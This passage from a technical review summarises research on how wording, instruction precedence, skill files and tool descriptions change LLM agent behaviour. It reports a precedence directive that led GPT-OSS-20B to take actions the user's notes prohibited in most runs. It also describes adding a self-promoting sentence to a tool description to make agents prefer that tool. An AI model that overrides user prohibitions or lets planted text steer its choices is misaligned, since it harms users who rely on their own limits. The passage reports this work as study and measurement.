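H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means the model refuses more readily overall.

As the wording became more specific, c fell from 0.506 to 0.435 to 0.363, while d′ stayed almost constant at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41. According to the equations for H and F, a model with the average values for the vague wording would refuse 75% of unsafe requests and 4.6% of safe ones. With the most specific wording, it would refuse 80% and 5.8%. The three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result comes mainly from ten open models.

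A precedence clause can also apply to conflicts that its author didn't have in mind. Pandey's directive didn't mention safety or permissions, and a developer might write such a sentence to settle which server address to use. Without it, GPT-OSS-20B usually declined to delete accounts, migrate databases or take similar actions that the user's saved notes prohibited. When the directive was included, the model followed it as written and took such actions in 90% of runs. An "unless" clause that names the exception would have a narrower effect.

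Prompts can also rank instructions with numbers instead of phrases. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tagged each instruction in a message with a privilege level and told the model to follow the one with the lower number when instructions conflicted. In a second format, the higher number took priority. Changing only the format lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%, although the ranking of the instructions stayed the same.

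Even the best models passed fewer than half of these tasks, but a single mistake failed the whole task. Tasks in one of the two sets averaged 12.8 rules, so a model that followed each rule 93% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 40% of the tasks. Laddha and colleagues tested simpler conflicts, in which they numbered the instructions from 1 to 6. Qwen3.5-122B followed the ranking in 76% of replies that chose an option, and in 95% when it reasoned first.

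### Capitals, repetition and "must"

Writers also signal priority through emphasis. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) changed the capitalization of words in 500 sentences and checked which word a model picked as the focus. When the whole sentence had the same casing, the model picked the target word 11% to 13% of the time. When the target stood out in capitals, the model picked it about 93% of the time under two of the three schemes tested and 35% under the third. The capitalized word also received more attention inside the model.

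Capitals seem to work by contrast, so a skill file that puts every rule in capitals may emphasize none of them. The experiment didn't test whether a capitalized rule wins a conflict, and a word can stand out to a model without getting priority. Pandey's directive also used capitals, but it combined them with strong language and placement at the top of the prompt, so its effect can't be attributed to the capitals.

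Geng and colleagues stated the task in both the system prompt and the user's message, but did not repeat the rule. With short prompts, this repetition made five of six models follow the system's rule less often. GPT-4o's rate fell from 47.0% to 31.3% and Llama 70B's from 14.2% to 4.9%, while GPT-4o mini's rose from 42.7% to 54.2%. Repeating the rule itself might have a different effect.

The strength of a verb can also decide a conflict, as it did when Okamoto and colleagues set a purchasing rule against a lower price. But models may not rank verbs by strength as people do. *Deontological Keyword Bias* reports that linguists rank "must" as strongest, then "ought to", then "should". The models it tested treated "ought to" as strongest, then "must", then "should". The models' ranking comes from judgments about moral duties, so it may not apply to instructions in a prompt. Stating which rule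 wins is still safer than giving one rule "must" and the other "should", since the verbs indicate only how binding each rule is and the model has to compare them itself.

### Reading the winner inside the model

When a model follows the user's instruction over a conflicting system prompt, it may have failed to detect the conflict, or it may have detected it and followed the user anyway. Balp-Straffon and colleagues looked for evidence in Llama-3.1-8B, which almost never followed the system prompt. They trained linear probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt to predict which instruction the reply would follow. The best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

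Much of this could come from knowing which rules were in conflict, since some rules win far more often than others. A classifier that knew only the pair of rules, the wording around them and which rule was in the system prompt reached 0.80. That is 17 points lower, so the activations contain more about the outcome than those features do. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B (0.95 with activations, 0.75 with only those features) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93 and 0.77).

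The probes may not have found a general signal that the system instruction will prevail. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on one category of conflict and tested on another averaged 0.50 accuracy, no better than guessing; in gpt-oss-20b, they averaged 0.56. Each kind of conflict may have its own signal, which could help explain why a phrase that settles one conflict fails in another.

The researchers used steering to test whether such signals affect the reply. They trained a probe for each of four conflicts, averaged the four probe directions, and added the result to Llama's activations at layer 12. The share of coherent replies that followed the system prompt rose from 0.132 to 0.530, an increase of about 2 in log-odds. Each conflict had two versions, depending on which rule was in the system prompt. The share exceeded 0.65 in six of these eight versions but barely changed in the other two.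 Another direction separated the two outcomes better, but adding it raised the overall share only to 0.156.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, compared system prompts with social cues in the same Llama model. In the social version, both rules were in the user's message, and the text attributed them to sources of different standing, such as a CEO and an intern, or a majority and a minority of professionals. Zeng measured how much attention to each rule raised or lowered the logit of the first word of the reply:

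| | System against user | Majority against minority |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked rule contributed more | 6.5% | 71.0% |
| The two rules pushed in opposite directions | 25.6% | 16.4% |
| Of those, the higher-ranked rule favored the chosen word | 10.9% | 71.7% |

The model showed more signs of internal conflict when a system prompt opposed a user, but it followed the higher-ranked rule far more often when the cue was social. A few words about who supports a rule may therefore influence the model more than placing the rule in the system prompt, at least in this model. The two versions also differ in format, since only the system–user version splits the rules between two messages.

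Zeng then tried to use the social signal to make the model favor the system prompt. The steering direction was the average activation for social conflicts minus the average for system–user conflicts. In a test with opposing length limits, steering shortened the answer whether the short limit came from the system or the user, so it didn't make the model favor the system prompt. Zeng concludes that the direction strengthens instruction following regardless of role, but it may just have made answers shorter.

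Recognizing a conflict also doesn't ensure that a model resolves it correctly. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the process into identifying the relevant instructions, deciding which take priority, and writing a reply that follows the decision. Kariyappa and Suh gave Gemma-4-31B a system prompt that required English and a final user message that asked for French. With one unrelated exchange between the two, the model obeyed the system prompt 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. Yet when they asked the model directly whether the messages conflicted, it was almost always right, at every conversation length. Gemma-4-31B had the highest SAD in the tests by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, which used no intervening messages.

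Models seldom mention a conflict unless asked. In the study by Laddha and colleagues, at most 3% of replies that chose between two instructions flagged the conflict or hedged. In 89% of the runs in Pandey's test, the model did not mention the conflict, and agents that acted through a tool almost always did so without any accompanying text. The precedence directive made disclosure rarer still in GPT-OSS-20B, which stopped to ask the user in 31 runs without the directive and 11 with it. A developer whose skill file contains a conflict will usually have to discover it from what the agent does.

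## How a small difference grows through layers, generated text and agent steps

An edit to a prompt first changes a few token vectors. To affect behavior, that change has to carry through the network's layers to the next-token probabilities, alter at least one generated token and, in an agent, lead to a different action. The difference often grows along the way, but it can also disappear.

### Growth through the layers

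Liu and Chu used calculus to estimate how much rewording can change the log probability of a particular next token. Suppose two prompts have the same meaning, and let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors they produce at some layer. The *gradient* g measures how quickly the token's log probability changes as h₀ moves in each direction. When the two vectors are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

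ln p(h₁) − ln p(h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

where p(h) is the token's probability given the vector h. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so, to the same approximation,

|ln p(h₁) − ln p(h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

If the right-hand side is near 0, rewording can't change the probability much. Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 open models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient shrank with depth, but the distance between the two vectors grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The product of the gradient and the distance also grew.

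Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models spread out prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them. But they seem to have measured distance differently for the two models, which weakens the comparison. They scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, and two such vectors can be at most 2 apart, so the language model's distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors. Each layer of a language model adds to the residual stream, so the vectors can get longer with depth, and longer vectors can be farther apart even if their directions become more similar. For example, two vectors of length 10 at an angle of 60 degrees are 10 apart, while two vectors of length 100 at 40 degrees are about 68 apart.

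The study also compared how far seven types of edit moved the internal vectors. Typing errors usually moved them most, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Rearranging many tokens moved the vectors more than shifting a few. The paper's main text and appendix give opposite results on whether shifting tokens moves the vectors more than swapping in a synonym.

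Prompt templates affected the correct answer's logit more than the questions did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This effect may have little to do with which answer a model prefers. A letter is a more natural continuation after the templates that end with "Answer:" than after those that end with the last answer option. Switching between them could raise or lower the logits of all the letters together without changing the model's choice.

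### A high limit is not a large effect

The inequality limits how much the log probability can change, and the actual change may be far smaller. It depends on the angle θ between the gradient and the difference between the two vectors:

g · (h₁ − h₀) = ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖ × cos θ

If the vectors have 3,000 entries and the difference points in a random direction, cos θ is typically about 0.02, so the change would be about 2% of the limit. Differences between real prompts aren't random, but the example shows why you can't predict an effect from distance alone. However, Liu and Chu found that within a model family, models with higher average limits changed their answers more when prompts were reworded, although each family had only two or three models.

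A first-order approximation also becomes less accurate as the distance between the two vectors grows. A token with a probability of 90% has a log probability of −0.11, so its log probability can rise by at most 0.11, even if the linear formula predicts a larger rise. In other cases the formula can underestimate the change, so the limit it gives isn't guaranteed to hold at large distances. This creates a tension in the argument, because the formula requires the vectors to be close while the explanation of prompt sensitivity requires them to be far apart. Liu and Chu acknowledge that the linear approximation may introduce errors.

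They also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the formula. They replaced one prompt's vector at a chosen layer with the other prompt's vector, which reduced the distance there to 0, and let the model continue. (They call this steering, but it is a form of activation patching.) In Qwen1.5 4B, without the replacement, the log probability of the correct answer differed by 2.49 on average between two prompts, a factor of about 12 in probability. The difference fell to 1.66 when they made the replacement a quarter of the way through the layers, 1.06 at halfway, and 0.73 at three quarters.

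This result confirms that the internal difference carries the effect of the wording. The result doesn't show that the size of the difference matters more than its direction, because the replacement removes both. The larger effect in later layers is expected, because a later replacement leaves fewer layers in which the two runs can differ again.

### How words act together

An edit can also change how a model combines the other words in a prompt. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin and colleagues divided the log-odds of the correct answer into contributions from groups of words, which they call *interactions*. For example, "green hand" can mean a beginner, although neither word has that meaning alone. To measure this interaction, researchers hide one or both words and compare the resulting log-odds v:

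I = v(both words) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither word)

Suppose the log-odds of "beginner" are 1 with both "green" and "hand", −5.5 with only "green", −5 with only "hand", and −6 with neither. The interaction between the two words is then 1 + 5.5 + 5 − 6 = 5.5. A text with n words has 2ⁿ possible groups of words, but the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce a model's output closely.

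Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. They compared each important interaction under one template (I) and another (I′):

change = |I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)

This measure is 0 if an interaction stays the same, 0.67 if it doubles, and 2 if it reverses sign. Its average ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. When the template changed a model's answer, about half of the important interactions reversed sign, and only 3% to 7% stayed similar. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

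These figures may exaggerate how unstable the models are. The measure gives weak and strong interactions the same weight, and it relies on prompts with hidden words, which are unlike normal text. An interaction among k words is also calculated from 2ᵏ outputs, so small shifts in those outputs can accumulate. If each output shifts independently by a typical amount σ, an interaction between two words shifts by about 2σ and one among eight words by about 16σ. This could explain why the interactions with the most words were the least stable.

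Comparisons between models are more informative because they all use the same measure. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same family, and almost all models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than the versions without that training. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, were more sensitive than dense models, which use all of them. This was true even when both used a similar number of weights. Qin and colleagues suggest that changing the format may send the same text through different parts of a mixture-of-experts model.

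Adding examples to the prompt also lowered sensitivity, and for most models the first example helped most. This fits the idea that models infer their task from the prompt. All four factors mainly stabilized interactions among a few words. The pattern held when the researchers paraphrased or reordered instructions for open-ended tasks. But tests of typing errors give conflicting results on whether larger models are more robust, so the benefit of size may not extend to every kind of small edit.

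### Forking tokens

An internal difference has lasting consequences once it changes a generated token, because the model then continues from different text. In *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), researchers weakened a direction in Llama 3.2 3B's activations that favors common words, then had the model solve math problems. On one problem, the unmodified model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and left the birthday host out of its calculation. The modified model wrote "invited" instead of the comma, counted the host and got the right answer. The paper gives three such cases as illustrations, and they don't prove that the single token caused the different answer.

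Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of individual tokens more directly in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They call a token a *forking token* if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, then returned to each position in the answer, tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% (up to ten), and generated 30 continuations from each.

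In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Before the 34th token, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At that token the model wrote "Mia", the first name of Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967, and nearly all continuations then ended with the wrong answer. Some forks were much less obvious. In a math problem, the most likely answer was $3,528 if an opening parenthesis followed "weekly consumption" and $504 if the word "by" did, and both answers were wrong.

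The study covered 30 questions for each of seven tasks. The table's middle column gives the share of responses in which the likely final answers changed suddenly at some token. The last column gives the estimated chance of generating a whole response without choosing a token that greatly changes the likely outcome.

| Task | Responses with a sudden change | Chance of avoiding a major fork |
|---|---|---|
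| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |
| Math, multiple choice | 30% | 33% |
| Math, free answer | 27% | 18% |
| Broad knowledge | 43% | 13% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| Short stories | 7% | 27% |

The coin-flip results can look contradictory because the two columns measure different things. The sudden-change column counts changes along the path the model took, while the last column also counts forks onto paths it didn't take. A model can therefore seem settled on an answer and still have many points where it could take a different path. In six of the seven tasks, though, most responses had no sudden change along the path taken.

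These experiments changed the output directly, not the prompt. A prompt edit could have a similar effect if it changed which token the model chose at a fork. Whether it does depends on how close the leading candidates are in probability. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measures this by subtracting the second-highest probability from the highest. It treats a gap of 0.9 or more as settled and a gap of 0.3 or less as fully open. If there are only two candidates, a gap of 0.3 means 65% against 35%, and a shift of just over 0.6 in log-odds reverses their order. A gap of 0.9 requires a shift of almost 3.

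Another common measure is entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) calls the minority of tokens with high entropy "forking tokens". But a model can be uncertain about phrasing without being uncertain about the answer. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens helped plan a solution and most reflected variation in phrasing.

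### When a reasoning model settles on an answer

Recent reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, which gives a changed word many opportunities to affect the answer but also gives the model room to reconsider. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which the reasoning determines the answer. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. They kept only problems where reasoning had substantially increased the model's confidence in its answer.

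Confidence usually rose in one large jump. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. Both models then kept writing, often rechecking or questioning the answer, but this further reasoning had little effect on the answer.

The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition math problems. Changing 20% of the numbers before the decisive point left the final answer the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when the changes came afterward. Changing 50% lowered those figures to 27% and 72%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because late errors left the sound early reasoning in place, while in the tests with early errors the researchers removed all the later reasoning, where the model might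 have caught them.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) shows the same pattern in a single long solution. The researchers marked the ten places where the model's expected answer shifted most, and all ten were in the first 26% of the text. They also marked ten places with high entropy, but six of those came after the answer was already certain, where different wording did not change it.

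However, solutions that begin with different words can still involve similar reasoning. While solving a problem, gpt-oss-20b often reached provisional answers that it later revised. When it solved the same problem more than once, these provisional answers overlapped heavily between attempts, with a median Jaccard index of 0.71.

### Compounding over many steps

An agent makes many decisions in a row, so even a small effect on each one could add up. If an edit changes each choice with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it changes at least one of n choices is

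1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5% and 20 steps, this is 64%. With p = 1%, it is 18%.

Critics of language models have used the same formula to argue that long outputs must fail. If each token had a 1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer would be entirely correct only 0.004% of the time. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that errors elsewhere rarely matter. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens had to be right, the answer would succeed 61% of the time. Their argument is plausible but untested as a whole, because they relied on other researchers' results and didn't measure the error rates together on one test. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also rejects the assumption that errors are independent, because the model processes every token with the same weights.

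The same objections apply to the 64% figure. If the edit affected a rule that matters in only 5% of tasks, and changed every choice in those tasks, it would still change 5% of choices overall, but only 5% of runs would differ. A changed choice may also be harmless, as when an agent finds the same file with a different command.

### How agents' paths separate

A tiny difference can spread far even between agents given the same prompt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 real software problems. Two runs with the same setup typically first differed within the first 1% of the run. For one model, DeepSWE, the median first difference was at token 5 at its usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0.

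In one example at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B had to change the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Both wrote the same 93 tokens, then one wrote "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run guessed which file to look in and found the right one, but put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole folder, read the code more carefully and succeeded. The researchers chose this case because it is striking, and runs that differ in wording need not end differently.

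Across ten runs of the same setup, the best and worst overall success rates differed by only 2 to 6 percentage points, but results on individual problems varied much more. With one version of the surrounding software, DeepSWE solved 34.4% of the problems on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome would depend on the run for about 37% of problems. For Devstral 2, a stronger model, that share was 27% in its best setup. On problems like these, a small edit could be enough to change the result.

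Current models differ greatly in how soon repeated runs of the same task diverge. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 100 information-search tasks. Llama's runs had diverged by the second step in 50.5% of tasks, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was correct 71.7% of the time on tasks where its runs diverged early and 85.8% where they diverged late. Early divergence may have caused some of the errors, or harder tasks may have caused both the early divergence and the errors. Agreement at the second step was a poor predictor of failure.

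Those studies kept the prompt the same, but Zhang and Guo (*AgentDiff*, 2026) edited the questions they gave to ten models, which solved math problems or answered questions that required several facts. Rewording a question or replacing some words with synonyms changed the final answer 19.7 percentage points more often than comparable changes to order, formatting or irrelevant text. Without the Qwen models, the gap was 11.1 points. In an additional model, Qwen2.5 14B, the gap was only about 1 point on the tasks where Zhang and Guo expected a clear one.

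Some of the gap may reflect changes in meaning. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote the paraphrases, and another small model checked them. When a different model rejudged a sample of the results, the gap was positive in only 20 of 36 combinations of model, task and method. Zhang and Guo also didn't rerun the original questions, so we can't tell from their results how much either kind of edit exceeded the noise floor.

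Still, Zhang and Guo's ranking differs from Liu and Chu's measurements, in which formatting errors moved the internal vectors more than paraphrases did. If both results are right, the edits that move a model's vectors farthest aren't the ones most likely to change its answer. But Liu and Chu's paraphrases replaced at most three words, while Zhang and Guo's often rewrote the whole question.

Zhang and Guo also tracked the edits' effects across the steps of Qwen2.5 14B's solutions. Rewording left the first step about as similar to the original as formatting changes did. From the second step on, the reworded runs were less similar to the original than the reformatted ones, by 0.06 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the divergence lasted only 0.17 steps longer on average, which is little evidence that the effects of rewording keep growing.

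### When agents recover

Agents can often notice and correct their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,403 agent errors. The agents recovered without help from 54.8% of the 1,202 errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% of the 201 in web tasks. Recovery typically took two or three steps. For example, one agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the problem on the next step, and returned to the airline's website three steps later.

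Recovery rates depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors in desktop tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a rate of 18.7% for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, though on different tasks.

Suppose again that an edit has an independent 5% chance of changing the agent's choice at each of 20 steps, and that every change is a mistake. If the agent corrects 54.8% of its mistakes, the chance that at least one remains falls from 64% to 37%. At Qwen3-8B's recovery rate, it falls to 56%. This calculation is only a rough guide because the errors in these studies didn't come from edits to the prompt. Still, recovery may be one reason why rewording skill files tends to have small effects on agents.

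Correcting only some mistakes may not be enough for an agent to complete its task. In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Harder tasks probably explain part of this pattern, since a run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors.

An agent also can't correct a mistake until there is some sign of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. By then, the agent may have built many steps on the mistake.

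Mistakes that stay in the prompt can also lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls this *self-conditioning*. Telling a model to check its own work did not fully prevent it. Keeping only the most recent turns in the prompt helped, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning occurred in experiments with Qwen3 models regardless of their size, but disappeared when they used their reasoning mode.

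## What edits to real system prompts and skill files do

Researchers designed most of the edits described so far to isolate one mechanism, whereas developers usually edit a prompt because an agent isn't doing what they want. Telling the agent something new often changes its behavior a great deal, but rephrasing an existing instruction rarely does. Rewording the short description that helps an agent decide whether to open a skill file is a partial exception.

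### How people revise skill files

In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the edit histories of skill files in public code repositories. Of 7,959 files, 3,159 had at least two versions, and the first and last versions differed in 2,608. Of those 2,608 files, 55% gained or lost a firm rule, a conditional rule or a numbered step. Another 19% had changes to examples or code but not to rules, and 14% had changes only to prose. The median file grew by 18 words.

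*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) traced skills that developers had copied from a public registry into their own projects and found that 53% of the copies never changed afterward. Developers who did maintain their skills mostly added text and rarely changed the rules about how the agent should interact with users or recover from failures.

### Measuring the effect of one added rule

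To measure what a revision does, Wang and colleagues looked for added lines that give an order and name a specific command, file path or identifier, such as "run `allium check`". They turned 396 of these rules into tests. For each rule, a language model wrote a realistic request that requires the rule but doesn't mention it. Other models then answered the request twice, once with the old version of the skill file in the prompt and once with the new version. An answer passed if it contained the command or path from the rule.

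Sixteen open models answered 300 of these requests five times under each version. On average, 25% of answers passed with the old file and 66% with the new one, a gain of 41 percentage points, or about 1.7 in log-odds. The gain was similar in every model, from 34 to 45 points, although the models ranged from 3.8 to 32 billion parameters and were released between late 2023 and early 2026. Five closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.5, gained 42 to 45 points on a smaller set of requests. Changing a verb of obligation had far less uniform effects in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues.

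A search for an exact string can miss answers that follow the rule using different wording. Human annotators judged a sample of 240 answers without knowing which version of the file the model had been given. Their judgments imply a larger gain, about 0.52.

Revisions that changed only prose or examples raised compliance by just 0.017 in a test of four models. That figure is the change in compliance with a rule that stayed the same, whereas the 0.41 is the effect of a new rule on compliance with that rule. The new prose could still have changed the tone or content of the answers in ways the test didn't measure, but the small figure is good evidence that rewriting the surrounding text usually leaves a concrete rule about as effective as before.

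### Separating the rule from the rest of the revision

A revision can change many lines at once, so the added rule may not be what caused the gain. Wang and colleagues therefore tested four extra versions of each file on four of the models:

| Version | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old file plus only the new rule | The rule causes the gain | About two thirds of the full gain |
| New file without the rule | Other changes cause the gain | Compliance about 0.21 lower than with the complete new file |
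| Old file plus unrelated skill text, as long as the revision's growth | Any added text causes the gain | No detectable effect |
| Old file plus a sentence that only names the command or path | The model just needs to see the name | Compliance 0.15 lower than with the rule |

The full gain in these four models was about 0.40, so adding only the rule raised compliance by about 0.27. Merely naming the command or path would account for about 0.12 of that, and the other 0.15 came from stating what to do with it.

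The new file without the rule still did about 0.19 better than the old file. The sum of 0.27 and 0.19 is more than 0.40, so the rule and the rest of the revision seem to partly duplicate each other. For example, another new line may mention the same command.

The unrelated text rules out a simple effect of length, but irrelevant instructions can still change what a model does. For that reason, *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026), which used a similar control, warns against treating it as a harmless placebo.

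### New information and repetition

The gain in compliance came mainly from rules that named a command or path the old file didn't mention. Compliance with those rules started at 5% and rose by 51 to 66 percentage points, depending on the model. When the old file already contained the command or path, compliance started at 61% and rose by only 8 points.

A rate that starts at 61% has less room to rise, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because the average gain in log-odds was about 3.5 for new names and 0.35 for old ones. Wang and colleagues examined 30 of the 107 cases in which the name was already present. In 18 of them, the added line only restated an existing rule, for instance by moving it from a table to a list. These edits barely changed the meaning, so there was little reason for model behavior to change.

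Deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 0.27 to 0.33 in eight models. The drop averaged 0.12 when the rule was a duplicate and 0.58 when the maintainer had replaced it with a different one, though each figure comes from fewer than 30 rules.

Adding a rule also made models use the new command or path 2 to 6 points more often on requests that didn't need the rule. Most everyday requests may not need it. The researchers estimate that only 25% of later code changes in the relevant parts of a project needed it. If so, the average gain across those changes would be about 0.25 × 0.41, or 0.10.

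These results apply to concrete rules that a program can check. The selection process kept only 17% of the candidate rules and underrepresented prohibitions and conditional rules. None of the models used a reasoning mode, which might change how they respond to a revision.

### How much of the gain agents keep

The gain was smaller when the skill file was part of a longer prompt. Wang and colleagues placed it in a typical coding agent's prompt, with tool descriptions and a record of earlier steps. Four open models kept about three fifths of their gain when the prompt was 15,000 tokens long, and about two fifths at 40,000 tokens.

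The researchers also gave four agents 80 tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a project where they could run commands and write files. An agent had to take the action the rule required, such as running a command, not just mention it. In one setup, the prompt contained the whole skill file. In the other, it contained only the skill's name and description, and the agent decided whether to open the file, as in real products.

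| Agent | Took the action, old file → new file | Gain with the file in the prompt | Gain when the agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 42% → 58% | 16 points | 7 points |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 42% → 62% | 20 points | 8 points |
| Devstral Small | 44% → 80% | 36 points | 13 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% → 81% | 19 points | 19 points |

On average, the gain fell from 23 points to 12 when agents had to open the file themselves. Qwen 3.5-27B still opened it in 89% of runs and Claude in 88%. One problem was that the sandbox showed only the first and last 2,000 characters of a command's output, so the new rule didn't appear in about 30% of these two agents' reads of the file. Agents that can see whole files might keep more of the gain. When the rule appeared, Claude acted on it in 88% of runs and Qwen in 61%.

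Taking the required action doesn't guarantee a correct result. Human judges rated the results without knowing which version of the file each agent had used. When the file was in the prompt, the share rated correct was 13 percentage points higher with the new version for the two Qwen models. It was 6 points higher for Claude, which could be chance.

### Why the description matters more than its length suggests

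A skill's description can have at most 1,024 characters. According to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), the name and description take up about 100 tokens at startup, and the body can add up to 5,000 once the agent activates the skill. The name and description help determine whether the agent activates the skill, and therefore whether the body has any effect.

Suppose that an agent takes some action at a rate b without the skill's body, and that loading the body raises this rate by e. If the agent loads the skill with probability q, the overall rate is

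b + q × e

Editing one rule in the body changes e for the action that rule concerns, while editing the description changes q, which scales the effect of every rule in the body. The losses also compound when a task needs several skills. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an agent with an independent 60% chance of loading each of four skills would load all four only 13% of the time.

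In *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), agents opened at least one skill in anywhere from none to all 40 audits, depending on the model and the software around it. GPT-5.5 in Codex was the only setup that opened skills consistently, and the only one in which skills greatly improved detection.

*AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports a similar problem at Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js. Vercel gave a coding agent a skill with documentation for new Next.js features. The agent did not open the skill in 56% of cases, and it passed 53% of the tests with or without the skill. Vercel then added an instruction to AGENTS.md to explore the project first and then open the skill. With that instruction, the agent opened the skill in more than 95% of cases and passed 79% of the tests.

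Vercel also found that the wording of this instruction mattered. When told "You MUST invoke the skill", the agent read the documentation first and tended to miss details of the project. It did better when told to explore the project first. These two wordings prescribe different orders of work, so the result isn't evidence that rewording alone changes behavior. The sample was also probably small. All the published pass rates are consistent with 19 tests, in which case the rise from 53% to 79% was from 10 passes to 15.

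### Edits to skill descriptions

Lee and colleagues plan to test directly how the wording of a skill's description affects whether a model loads the skill. They will combine four levels of detail in the skill's name with four in its description. The most detailed description also states when to use the skill. They have published the design but no results yet.

Shortening a description can stop a skill from loading. *SkillReducer* (2026) compressed the descriptions of 600 skills and checked whether Claude Code loaded each one. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, 64 of the skills hadn't loaded even with their original descriptions. Of the other 536, only 252 passed with the compressed description alone, and the rest needed some or all of the original text back. Lee and colleagues note that the study didn't report repeated runs of the same description, so some of the failures may be noise.

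Removing the conditions for using each skill can also make an agent load too much. *SkillSeam* (Kang, 2026) replaced descriptions that stated clear yes-or-no conditions with bland labels. Conflicts over which skill to use rose from 3 of 32 tasks to 30, and the agent loaded 3.7 times as much skill text. Accuracy fell by only 3.1 points, or about one task, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed most of the change. The skill collection already had four other deliberate defects, and the effect might be smaller in a well-organized one.

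Kang also tested how overlapping skill descriptions affect an agent's sensitivity to the user's wording. The agent had a skill for recording expenses and a second, unrelated skill. In 16 pairs of requests, rewordings such as changing "record one personal expense" to "log one personal purchase" never changed which skill it opened first. Kang then replaced the unrelated skill with an equally long one that covered expenses under a synonym, so a synonym in the request could now favor one skill over the other. With this replacement, the rewording changed the agent's choice in 8 of the 16 pairs.

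Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* describes the same tradeoff for skill authors. An overly broad description makes a skill load when it isn't needed, and an overly narrow one may keep it from ever loading. Anthropic's tool for revising descriptions improved loading for five of six public skills, but the company doesn't say by how much.

### Edits to tool descriptions

Agents also choose tools by their descriptions. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, gave models two identical tools and added a sentence to the description of one. The order of the tools matters a great deal, since GPT-4.1 correctly used the first of two identical tools in 80.2% of tests and the second in 13.6%. The researchers therefore ran each test in both orders. The table shows how often the models correctly used the edited tool and the original:

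| Added sentence | GPT-4.1, edited / original | Qwen2.5-7B, edited / original |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the most effective function for this purpose." | 79.5% / 18.0% | 58.1% / 18.2% |
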